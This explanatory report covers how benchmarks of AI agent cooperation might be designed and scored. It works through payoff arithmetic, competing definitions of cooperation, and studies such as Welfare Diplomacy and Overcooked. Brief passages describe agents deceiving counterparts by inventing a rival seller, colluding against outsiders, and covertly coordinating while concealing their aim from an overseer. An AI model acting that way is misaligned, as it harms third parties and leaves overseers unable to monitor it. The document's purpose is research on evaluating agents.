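# What benchmark should judge whether AI agents cooperate well with people

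## The choices behind any test of cooperation

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) research is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. A benchmark of cooperation measures how well an AI system works, bargains or shares with others. The systems tested are agents, which choose actions or messages over several steps in pursuit of a goal. Agents now write software alongside people, make offers to customers on behalf of companies and book things for their users, but researchers have no agreed way to tell whether they do any of it well. Much of the difficulty lies in choices that a benchmark's designers must make before they run any tests.

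### Three everyday interactions

A programmer writes code with an AI assistant. The programmer is the assistant's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The programmer is also its partner, meaning whoever an agent interacts with in a test, whether a person, a simulated person or another program. Both have the same goal, a working program, and the best outcome for one is the best for the other. This is a shared-interest situation. Even with shared interests, the work can suffer if the assistant rewrites a file that the programmer is halfway through editing.

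In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) count agents as sharing an interest only if they win or lose as a team. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not qualify, even though their goals are symmetric. Few pairs of people meet this condition exactly, since even teammates may care who scores the winning point. A coding assistant may not meet it either, because it can have several principals whose wishes can differ. The AI developer Anthropic, for instance, lists itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users as principals of its model Claude.

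In June 2026 two motoring sites reported on a car owner who had agreed a price at which a dealer would buy back his car. He thought he had out-bargained a salesman, but the offer came from a chatbot, and the dealer revoked it. Here the chatbot is the agent, the dealer is its principal, and the owner is the counterpart, meaning a person on the other side of an interaction in which the agent acts for someone else. According to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), the chatbot offered too much, but Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, thought the price fair enough.

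Suppose the owner would accept any price above $30,000 and the dealer would profit at any price below $34,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so both want a deal, but each extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. A situation like this, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, is called mixed-motive. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls the relation between an agent and its principal "vertical", because the principal's wishes take priority, and the relation between parties with separate interests "horizontal". The chatbot could fail the dealer by paying too much, or fail the owner by misleading him, and a test that measured only the principal's satisfaction would miss the second failure. Sometimes both sides use agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents spent a week buying, selling and haggling for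 the company's employees in an office marketplace, so each agent dealt with another agent that represented a person.

In the third interaction, the agent may never communicate with the people it affects. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is slightly more convenient for the user but leaves strangers without a table. If everybody's assistant does the same, nobody can book, including the original user. This is a social dilemma, a mixed-motive situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if nobody cooperates.

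Chess differs from the other three because whatever helps one player hurts the other, so the players have nothing to cooperate on. Such purely competitive situations are rarer than the attention they get suggests. Dafoe and colleagues cite a standard catalogue of the simplest games, in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst. In the overwhelming majority of its 144 distinct games, the players share some interests.

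### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study the social dilemma in its smallest form, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The points below come from Anwar and Georgalos's *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people played the game against a chatbot.

| Agent's choice | Partner's choice | Agent's points | Partner's points | Joint payoff |
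|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 37 | 0 | 37 |
| Defect | Defect | 17 | 17 | 34 |

In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting yields 37 instead of 30 if the other cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 17, when each could have had 30. Any four payoffs ranked in this order create the same problem. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that researchers often also require twice the payoff for joint cooperation to exceed the sum of the two players' payoffs when only one defects. Here 60 exceeds 37, so the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

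This game gives two simple measures. The cooperation rate is the share of choices that are cooperative, and the joint payoff is the sum of what all parties gain. Two pairs can have the same cooperation rate but different joint payoffs. If one pair plays ten rounds, cooperating together in five and defecting together in five, their cooperation rate is 50% and their joint payoff is 470, or 235 each. If one player in another pair always cooperates and the other always defects, their cooperation rate over ten rounds is also 50%, but their joint payoff is 370, and all of it goes to the defector. If the cooperating player is the agent under test and the tester counts only the agent's choices, the cooperation rate is 100%.

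Repetition gives the players a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another one, and that the partner follows a rule known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect for ever. A player who defects against this partner gains 7 points at once (37 instead of 30) and loses 13 in every later round (17 instead of 30). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation pays as long as

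13 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, which gives δ ≥ (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35.

Anwar and Georgalos set the chance of another round at 0.8, which makes a match last five rounds on average. Steady cooperation with a grim-trigger partner then earns an expected 150 points, while defecting from the start earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. If the chance were only 0.2, cooperating would earn 37.5 and defecting 41.25, so the threat of retaliation would be too weak to deter defection.

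Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If each player expects the other always to defect, neither has a reason to cooperate, however long the match lasts. Uncertainty about the partner also raises the required chance of another round. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to follow grim trigger or always defect does better by cooperating only if that chance is at least 24/37, about 0.65.

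Human players behave only roughly as this reasoning suggests. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. By their seventh match, 49% of players opened with cooperation in games where the threat of permanent defection could sustain it, against 14% in games where it could not. Since about half still opened with defection when cooperation could have been sustained, the outcome of a test depends partly on what the partner expects of the agent, which the payoffs alone don't determine.

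### Capability and propensity

An agent that defects may have failed to see that cooperating would benefit it, or it may have seen this and defected anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, separates these two possibilities in two calls for proposals. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* covers what a system can do. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* covers what it tends to do, with examples that include vengefulness, spite and attachment to a particular idea of fairness.

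Capability and propensity call for different tests. To measure capability, a tester would tell the agent to reach the best result for everyone and see how close it gets. To measure propensity, the tester would give it an ordinary instruction, such as "buy this car for me", and watch how it treats the seller. If a benchmark's designer does not say which of these it measures, readers cannot interpret a low score or choose a remedy, since better reasoning will not help an agent that reasons well but prefers to exploit people. Baumann (2022) makes a related point in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, citing wars as evidence that intelligent parties can still fail to cooperate.

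A high score should be interpreted with the same care because, as the Foundation warns, many of the relevant capabilities are dual-use. An agent that can work out what a seller really needs can use that knowledge to find a trade that suits both sides, or to find out how far it can push the price down.

A benchmark that measures propensity to cooperate can give its highest score to an agent that is easy to exploit. An agent that cooperates in every round of the prisoner's dilemma has a perfect cooperation rate, but against a partner who always defects it earns 0 points a round while the partner earns 37. The Foundation therefore distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, arguing that few people would deploy such an agent. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, loses to the same defector only in the first round and earns 17 points in each round after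 that. Its cooperation rate in that match is far lower, but most principals would still rather have it act for them.

### What a designer has to fix

Designers of competitive games avoid most of this trouble because they only have to check who won. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google launched Game Arena, a platform where language models play one another at chess, and praised games for their "clear, unambiguous signal of success". Cooperation has no such obvious measure, because a good deal has no winner and the parties may disagree about how good it was.

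Much depends on what the designer of a cooperation benchmark counts as cooperation, how they score it, which situations they include and how they weight them, who the partners are, and what figure they compare the result with. In an early attempt, *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) ran 25 algorithms through the catalogue of 144 simple games, ranked them on six measures, and also tested the most successful one with people.

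In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative move is obvious. In richer settings, as Baumann observes, one side may consider an outcome fair while the other considers it exploitation, even when both can see all the payoffs. Crandall and colleagues also used a game in which two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three, then score points for their sets. One even split gives them 18 points each. If one player takes all the square blocks, that player scores 40 and the other scores 10, which looks like exploitation. But if the players take turns getting the squares from round to round, each averages 25. Crandall and colleagues treated this alternation as the cooperative solution, based on a formal standard from bargaining theory, but an observer who judged each round separately would have rated it unfair.

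After defining cooperation, a benchmark's designers must still choose how to score it. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes two common measures of the collective good: the sum of everyone's payoffs and the payoff of whoever does worst. With the payoffs above, one-sided defection is better than mutual defection by the sum (37 versus 34) but worse by the lowest payoff (0 versus 17). The choice of measure can also greatly change how agents rank. In matches of 50,000 rounds, an algorithm named Bully ranked first of the 25 on average payoff but twentieth on worst-case score.

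The choice of situations matters for a similar reason. Crandall and colleagues found that forgiving versions of tit-for-tat do well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full set of 144 games, where one such algorithm ranked between eighth and twenty-third depending on the measure and the length of the match. A benchmark of only prisoner's dilemmas would have overstated how well it performs in general. Including all 144 games avoids this bias but raises the question of how to weight them, because a plain average would count a game people never face as much as one they face daily.

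Results also depend on the partner. Baumann notes that no agent can reach a cooperative outcome with somebody who defects no matter what the agent does. Two competent agents can also fail because they learned different habits. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. In their set-up, the American rules meant pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the Indian rules meant pulling over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. In the study by Crandall and colleagues, S++, the algorithm that did best with other algorithms, did not reliably establish cooperation with people.

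Whether this last result counts as a failure depends on what it is compared with. S++ fell well short of full cooperation with its human partners, but it cooperated with them about as often as people cooperated with each other in the same studies. The human figure also varied with the test conditions, and the share of mutual cooperation between people doubled when Crandall and colleagues let the players send each other messages from a fixed list.

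## What counts as cooperation

Researchers can disagree about how cooperative an agent was in a prisoner's dilemma even when they know every payoff. The field has not settled on a formal definition of a cooperative agent, so students try to write their own in *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum. The main candidates measure different things: a choice, an outcome, a motive, a contribution or an ability.

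### Five definitions applied to one game

In the simplest definition, the designer labels one option "cooperate" and judges the agent by how often it chooses that option. Anwar and Georgalos measured their human participants this way. Labels are also easy to train on. *You Only Align Once* (2026) describes training examples in which an agent must end every reply by voting for option A, the cooperative one, and must keep to its principles even if others exploit it.

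*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for labelling an action "cooperation". Everyone must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, a player must sometimes gain by defecting, and switching from defection to cooperation must always raise the total payoff. The game with 37, 30, 17 and 0 points meets all three, but it meets the last only narrowly, since cooperating with a defector raises the total from 34 to 37. If mutual defection gave each player 19 points, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating with a defector would lower the total from 38 to 37.

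Another definition looks at the outcome. Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperation problems as situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. This suggests measuring how much of the possible improvement they achieve. If J is the joint payoff, a designer can rescale it so that mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1:

(J − 34)/(60 − 34)

One-sided defection, with a joint payoff of 37, scores 3/26, or about 0.12. The score is the same whichever player defected, so it doesn't show which one cooperated.

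Baumann defines cooperativeness by what the agent is trying to achieve. If V₁ is the agent's expected payoff and V₂ is the partner's, the agent chooses whatever maximises

V₁ + α × V₂

where α runs from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation). Suppose the partner is going to cooperate in a single round. Cooperating is then worth 30 + 30α to the agent and defecting is worth 37, so the agent cooperates if α is above 7/30, or about 0.23. If the partner is going to defect, cooperating is worth 37α and defecting 17 + 17α, so the agent cooperates only if α is above 0.85. An agent that cares half as much about its partner as about itself will therefore cooperate with people it expects to cooperate and defect against people it expects to defect, even though nobody gave it a rule about reciprocity.

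It is hard to infer α from behaviour, because an agent with α = 0 may also cooperate just to avoid retaliation in later rounds. In the simulations of *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), planning further ahead did not measurably change how much weight agents had to put on each other's payoffs to reach 80% mutual cooperation. But it made them more sensitive to how a partner would respond, which could greatly raise cooperation if they expected strong reciprocity and slightly lower it if they didn't. According to *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), similarity may also lead agents that value each other only as a means to coordinate, because it makes shared goals and easy coordination more likely.

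Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026), in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, compare what an agent did with what a self-interested actor would have brought about in similar circumstances. They take the other agents' behaviour as given and let the tester choose how far ahead to look. For a single round, a simple version of this measure is

partner's payoff − partner's payoff if the agent had acted selfishly

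A selfish agent defects when there is only one round. An agent that cooperates therefore gives its partner 30 more points than a selfish agent would if the partner cooperates, and 20 more (37 instead of 17) if the partner defects.

The result changes if the tester looks further ahead. Over a whole match with a grim-trigger partner and a 0.8 chance of another round, a selfish actor would cooperate too, so steady cooperation scores 0. Cooperation also scores 0 when the agent and its partner share the same interests. For example, a coding assistant whose only goal is a working program does what a selfish agent with that goal would do, so it scores 0 however good it is to work with.

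The table applies these four definitions to a single round, assuming that the agent correctly predicts its partner's choice.

| Agent's choice | Partner's choice | Label | Rescaled joint payoff | Weight α behind the agent's choice | Partner's gain compared with a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 | above 0.23 | 30 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1 | 0.12 | above 0.85 | 20 |
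| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 0.12 | below 0.23 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | below 0.85 | 0 |

An ability, by contrast, can only be seen over many interactions. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve goals that bring mutual gains, in many environments and with many kinds of partner.

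Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, had already written a formula of this kind for social intelligence in general. Without its finer details, it is a double weighted sum:

Σ (weight of environment) × Σ (weight of partners) × (agent's average reward)

They conclude that social intelligence is relative to the other agents present, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance of another round, and half the partners follow grim trigger while the other half always defect. Tit-for-tat earns an expected 150 points against grim trigger and 68 against the defectors, an average of 109. An agent that always defects averages 95, and one that always cooperates averages 75. But if fewer than about 27% of the partners follow grim trigger, always defecting beats tit-for-tat.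 And if half the partners always cooperate and half always defect, the constant defector scores well above the other two, averaging 135, because it earns 185 from every cooperator it exploits.

Smith and colleagues want to avoid rewarding exploitation, so they use only "cooperation-eliciting" situations, in which an agent does well if and only if it takes the chances for mutual gain. They label strategies as cooperative or non-cooperative beforehand, and base an agent's score on the proportion of players whose strategies are jointly cooperative. Their definition of an ability therefore relies on labels in practice, although these labels apply to whole strategies in varied settings rather than to a single option in one game.

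### Obedience, altruism, coordination and politeness

An obedient agent does what its principal says, regardless of how that affects anyone else. An agent trained to vote for option A looks perfectly cooperative when A is the cooperative option. If a tester made B the cooperative option and the agent still voted for A, that would show it had learned to follow an instruction rather than to cooperate. A dealer's chatbot is also obedient if it lies to a car owner on the dealer's instructions, but the owner would hardly call it cooperative.

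Altruism means helping others at a cost to oneself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists it separately from looking for Pareto improvements, changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. A game from Willis and colleagues' experiments illustrates the difference. Five agents walk around eating mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it, a green one gives 2 points shared among all five, and a blue one gives 3 points shared among the four who did not eat it. Willis and colleagues describe red as self-interest, green as prosocial behaviour and blue as altruism.

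Green seems closest to cooperation, since everybody gains, including the eater. But an agent that follows Baumann's formula would never choose it if the other two were available. Leaving aside how the mushrooms regrow, red is worth 1 to such an agent, green 0.4 + 1.6α and blue 3α. Red is best if α is below a third, and blue if it is above. The formula can describe selfish agents and altruistic ones, but not agents that prefer everybody to gain.

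Coordination is the problem of matching each other's choices. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* uses "coordination" when agents' goals are aligned, and "cooperation" when agents can gain from working together but there are also many possibilities for conflict. The two can look alike to an observer. If the reward for defecting on a cooperator falls from 37 to 27 points, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which nobody can gain by exploiting a cooperator. A selfish player who is less than 85% sure that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) calls this "coordination risk" and distinguishes the resulting failures from direct defection and free-riding. An agent that defects in a stag hunt may simply be cautious, and letting the players talk beforehand could solve the problem.

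Politeness concerns how an agent treats people, whatever it does for them. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo do not count an agent as socially intelligent if it is very sociable but performs poorly. Still, politeness can affect whether cooperation lasts. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) describes a hypothetical team leader, Alice, whose AI assistant sends terse, impersonal updates and assigns work unfairly to colleagues with personal constraints. The colleagues stop mentioning their constraints, the assistant never asks about them, and Alice eventually gives up on it. Politeness alone would not have fixed how the assistant divided the work, but it might have kept people talking to the assistant.

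### Agents that give too much, misread the game or bargain hard

*You Only Align Once* also contains a prompt telling the agent that it "would rather be taken advantage of than take advantage of others". An agent that followed this completely would get a perfect cooperation rate and the highest α on Baumann's scale. It would also gain 20 points on the comparison with a selfish actor each time somebody defected on it. Only a measure that includes the agent's own results with hostile partners would reveal a problem.

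If the parties can pay each other, the joint payoff doesn't show whether both of them gain. In the car sale, both sides gain at any price between $30,000 and $34,000. At $32,000, each gains $2,000. At $36,000, the owner gains $6,000 and the dealer loses $2,000. The joint gain is $4,000 at both prices, so a chatbot that overpays gets the same score as one that splits the gains evenly.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) found a similar weakness in language models playing a board game about war and negotiation. Most of the agents achieved high welfare by disarming together, but were highly exploitable when they faced players designed to take advantage of them. The paper therefore reports exploitability separately from welfare.

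An agent can also cooperate by mistake. Suppose a selfish agent reads the 37 in the payoff table as 27. It then believes it is in a stag hunt and cooperates with anyone it trusts. If the partner cooperates too, the label and the rescaled joint payoff both give the agent a perfect score. Inferring α from its choice would give a value above 0.23, when its true α is 0. The agent also gets 30 points in the comparison with a selfish actor, because that actor would have read the table correctly.

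In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that cooperation resulting from "strategic incompetence" could be falsely reassuring, since the agent may stop cooperating once it gets better at pursuing its goals. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2023 experiment that gives some evidence of such cooperation in early models. Two agents running on GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates but largely ignored the chance of another round and the size of the reward for cooperating, both of which strongly affect human players' choices. Testers can look for this problem by changing the payoffs and checking whether the agent's choices change sensibly. A test across many games does this automatically, because a misreading that favours cooperation in one game will often hurt the agent in another.

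A purely outcome-based measure also differs from how people judge help. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue that these judgments depend on at least the person's intention and the difference the action made. The agent that misread the table made a difference to its partner without intending to help.

A firm bargainer, by contrast, can look worse than it is. Suppose the dealer's chatbot buys the car for $30,500 without lying or making threats. The owner gains $500 and the dealer gains $3,500. Both are better off than they would be without a sale, and many principals would want their agent to bargain like this.

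This chatbot gets full marks on joint payoff. Baumann's weight, α, doesn't describe its behavior well, because each extra dollar for the owner costs the dealer a dollar. With any α below 1, the agent should push the price as low as the owner will accept, and with α = 1 it should not care about the price at all. No value of α makes it prefer a price in the middle. Compared with a selfish actor, the chatbot gets little credit, at most the $500 by which it exceeded the owner's minimum.

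None of the five definitions distinguishes this chatbot from one that gets the same price by inventing a rival seller. A tester has to read the messages to tell them apart. *Fig* (2026), a system that elicits specific behaviours from groups of agents, has separate categories for some kinds of misconduct. It counts an act as betrayal only if there is evidence that the agent broke an established arrangement, commitment or expectation and benefited from doing so. Hard bargaining by an agent that promises little and keeps its promises is therefore not betrayal.

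### Cooperation at somebody else's expense

All of these cases involved two parties whose payoffs the designer had already decided to count. Suppose instead that a restaurant owner asks an assistant to write fake reviews of a competitor. The reviews would bring the owner $500 and cost the competitor $800. If the tester counts only the owner and the assistant, refusing looks uncooperative on every measure. If the tester also counts the competitor, refusing saves $300 overall. But if the competitor stood to lose only $400, writing the reviews would produce a net gain of $100, so adding up everyone's gains and losses is not enough to protect outsiders from harm.

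The same difficulty arises when two parties cooperate very well with each other. For example, two petrol stations might be playing a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high. By colluding, they raise their joint payoff from 34 to 60 and get the top score of 1. If motorists lose 40 points as a result, the total for everyone falls by 14.

*Fig*'s category of covert coordination covers agents that use hidden, indirect or unintended signals and conceal their shared aim from other players or an overseer. It would include a secret cartel but not two sellers that openly matched prices. Those sellers could even meet *Fig*'s definition of cooperation, which requires coordinated actions and a mutually beneficial outcome.

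Mukobi and colleagues tried to solve the problem through the design of the game. In standard Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets to capture supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. Since there is normally one winner, any alliance works against the players outside it. Mukobi and colleagues proposed three criteria for a better test:

- All players can do better by working together, and it is rational for each of them to do so.
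- Skilled play mainly requires abilities that promote cooperation among all players, with little use for betrayal or for deals at others' expense.
- Players prefer different efficient agreements and risk a worse outcome for everyone if they cannot settle on one.

Standard Diplomacy fails all three. In Welfare Diplomacy, each player's score for the year is the number of centres it holds minus its number of military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. A player with five centres and three units scores two points that year. It would score five by disarming completely, but would risk an invasion. Language-model agents took fewer centres from each other under these rules than in the standard game.

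Mukobi and colleagues also analysed a simplified version with at least six players. Everyone does better if they all disarm earlier, but early disarmament is stable only if the others can jointly punish any player who rearms. Some coordination against a single player is therefore part of keeping the peace, so it is harder to identify collusion just by looking for groups that act together.

A game in which skilled play must be cooperative towards everyone lets an agent do well without colluding, but it does not show whether the same agent would collude in a market where collusion is profitable. To find that out, a tester needs a situation like that of the petrol stations, with the motorists' losses included in the score.

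### Comparing one person's gains with another's

Counting more people makes an old objection to adding up payoffs more pressing. A sum assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone who receives it, which the payoffs don't establish. Suppose the partner's points are worth ten times as much as the agent's. Mutual cooperation then gives a total of 30 + 300 = 330. If the agent cooperates and the partner defects, the total is 0 + 370 = 370. The total is now highest when the partner exploits the agent, as it is for any factor above about 4.3.

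The objection still applies when payoffs are measured in money, since $500 may mean more to a car owner who is behind on rent than to a dealer. Baumann justifies adding weighted payoffs with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which an efficient policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities if everybody agrees on how likely each outcome is. The theorem supports using a weighted sum, but someone still has to choose the weights.

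One way around the problem is to use the Nash welfare, which subtracts from each player's payoff what that player would get without an agreement, then multiplies the results. Mukobi and colleagues use it in their experiments with this fallback set to zero. With the same fallback in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation scores 30 × 30 = 900, mutual defection 289 and one-sided defection 0. Making the partner's points worth ten times as much multiplies every score by ten and leaves the order unchanged. The product also favours an even split in the car sale, with 4 million at $32,000 and only 1.75 million at $30,500. Choosing the fallback is difficult, because a party with a better alternative can claim a larger share.

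Another approach compares the partner's payoff only with other payoffs the same partner could have received. Baumann mentions this as an alternative to α, with pure cooperation and pure defection as the two ends of the scale. Çelikok and colleagues propose a related measure, altruistic regret, which is how far the partner's actual payoff falls short of a baseline. To find the baseline, they take the stable outcomes, where neither side would gain by changing course alone, and discard any that another stable outcome beats for both sides. The baseline is the partner's lowest payoff among the outcomes that remain.

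This works well for colleagues who need to find a shared way of working, but it sets a low bar in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is the only stable outcome of a single round, so an agent that defects against a defector has zero regret. An agent that exploits a cooperator has a regret of 17.

Cooperation can also be defined without adding up the players' payoffs. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Interactions* defines it as two or more actors adopting policies that make at least one of them better off without making any other actor worse off. Starting from mutual defection, a move to mutual cooperation qualifies, because both players go from 17 to 30. One-sided cooperation doesn't, because the cooperator loses 17 points. This definition depends on the starting point. Baumann instead suggests judging learning agents by whether they end up at an outcome that cannot be improved for one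 player without hurting the other. In a single round, three of the four outcomes pass that test, including both in which one player exploits the other.

Smith and colleagues say they avoid having to compare one person's gains with another's because they already know which strategies in their scenarios are cooperative. This is reasonable if observers agree on the labels, as they would in the prisoner's dilemma. But in a price negotiation, deciding which offers are cooperative again raises the question of how to compare the two sides' gains.

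### Which definitions survive

The table shows whether each definition gives a sensible result in the hard cases. It includes the textbook definition, with no deal as the starting point.

| Definition | Gives everything away | Misread the game | Bargains firmly but honestly | Refuses to harm outsiders, or colludes against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option labelled cooperative | No | No | Depends on the label | Depends on the label |
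| Joint payoff | No | No | Yes | Only if outsiders count and lose more than the parties gain |
| Weight on the partner's payoff | No | No | No | Only if outsiders carry enough weight |
| Contrast with a selfish actor | No | No | No | Only if outsiders count |
| Mutual gains with many partners | Yes, if some partners exploit it | Yes, if the games vary enough | Yes | Only if outsiders count |
| Somebody better off, nobody worse off | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if outsiders count |

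The last two rows do best, and each covers weaknesses in the other. Testing an agent with many partners and games helps expose gullible and confused agents, while the condition that nobody ends up worse off rules out gains at an outsider's expense. Taken literally, however, that condition is too strict. A person who books the last table in a restaurant leaves the next caller worse off, and nobody would call that a failure to cooperate. Booking every table in town is different, but the condition rules out both. A designer who uses it has to decide which losses people are entitled to avoid, which depends partly on the duties of the agent's role.

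## Scoring work on a shared goal

When an agent and a person want the same result, nobody has to decide whose gain counts for more. But they produce the result together, so the team's score doesn't show what the agent contributed. A team can score well because the person made up for a poor agent, or because the agent did most of the work while ignoring the person.

A designer can score the result, how much the person and the agent relied on each other, or what the person thought of the agent. In experiments, which agent is best often depends on which of these scores is used.

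### Task success and mutual reliance

Much of the research on shared goals uses Overcooked, a video game about cooking together. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Both get the same reward for each delivery. In one of the two kitchens, the cooks have to pass things to each other to make any soup. In the other, either cook can make soup alone, but passing onions over a counter in the middle is more efficient.

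The reward measures task success. It is easy to record, and developers usually both train and rank Overcooked agents on it. But it goes up by the same amount no matter who does the work.

To measure reliance, Biswas and colleagues describe each action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts it makes true. Two actions by different cooks are interdependent if the earlier one creates what the later one needs. If add(a) is the set of facts that action a makes true, and pre(b) is the set that action b requires, the condition is

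add(a) ⊆ pre(b)

For example:

1. The person puts an onion on the counter, which makes "onion on counter" true.
2. The agent picks it up. It could not have done so unless "onion on counter" was true, so the two actions form a pair.
3. The tester follows the onion to see whether it ends up in a finished soup.
4. The tester also checks that the onion didn't go round in a circle. The person must not get it back in the same state, and the agent must not have held it in that state before.

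A pair that passes both checks is "constructive". Biswas and colleagues also count how often one cook makes an offer, such as leaving an onion on the counter, that the other never takes up.

The researchers recruited 36 students, five of whom took part only in a pilot, and paired them with four agents that other researchers had trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The table gives each agent's averages with its human partners.

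| Agent | Reward, passing optional | Constructive pairs, passing optional | People's offers ignored, passing optional | Reward, passing required | Constructive pairs, passing required | People's offers ignored, passing required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
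| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

The highest reward in the table, 76.2, came with fewer than two constructive pairs. COLE and its partners produced more than three unproductive pairs for every constructive one in that kitchen. Reward and constructive pairs were only weakly correlated (0.19) where passing was optional. The correlation was 0.81 where passing was required, but this is much less informative because every extra soup there needs extra hand-overs.

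The gap was clearer when each agent played with a copy of itself. In the kitchen where passing was optional, COLE and HSP both earned a reward of 120, but COLE made 10.23 constructive pairs and HSP only 1.82. A benchmark that recorded only the reward would have scored them equally.

### What people think of their partner

Some agents that do well on the task are unpleasant to work with. Psychologists have found that people judge one another mainly on warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested whether the same judgements predict which agents people want as partners.

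McKee and colleagues used a game called Coins, in which two players move around a room collecting coins in two colours, one for each player. In the standard version, a player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. This makes Coins a social dilemma rather than a shared-goal task. They trained selfish agents, which took every coin they could, and prosocial ones, which learned to leave the other player's coins alone. They also made clumsy versions of both by replacing half their moves with random ones.

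Across three studies, 501 people played with these agents and rated them. In the first two studies, each person played 12 rounds and compared the agents in pairs. People preferred agents they had rated as warmer. Among agents they had rated equally warm, they slightly preferred the ones they had rated as less competent, perhaps because a competent rival is better at taking coins.

In the third study, each of 301 participants played one round with one agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Each extra point in an agent's warmth rating roughly doubled the odds that the participant stayed with it, while its competence rating made no detectable difference. The ratings also predicted the choice better than the participant's own score did.

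A prosocial agent in Coins also leaves more points for its partner, so these results could partly reflect self-interest. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, avoided most of this problem by telling players to aim for the highest possible team score. A person and an agent moved around a circular arena and intercepted targets worth different numbers of points. Mayer and colleagues compared five agents:

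- Ignorant went for the best targets without regard to what the person was doing.
- Omit left out any target the person was already going to catch.
- Divide did the same and also stayed out of the person's half of the arena.
- Delay behaved like Omit but paused before choosing each new target.
- Bottom-Feeder also avoided the person's targets, and went for the least valuable of the rest.

Each of the 287 people in the analysis tried two of the agents and said which they preferred, once with up to five targets on screen and once with up to 15. Ignorant's teams had the highest average score with few targets, closely followed by Omit's. Omit's teams were slightly ahead with many targets, though the difference was too small to be sure of. But people chose Ignorant in only 20% of its comparisons with few targets and 23% with many, while they chose Omit in 65% and 62% of its comparisons.

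The gap between the person's score and the agent's predicted these choices, but neither score did on its own. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind more than getting ahead. When targets were scarce, they also disliked agents that took targets people were already chasing. A statistical model using scores and game events predicted 62% of choices, while one using people's ratings of the agents predicted more than 80%.

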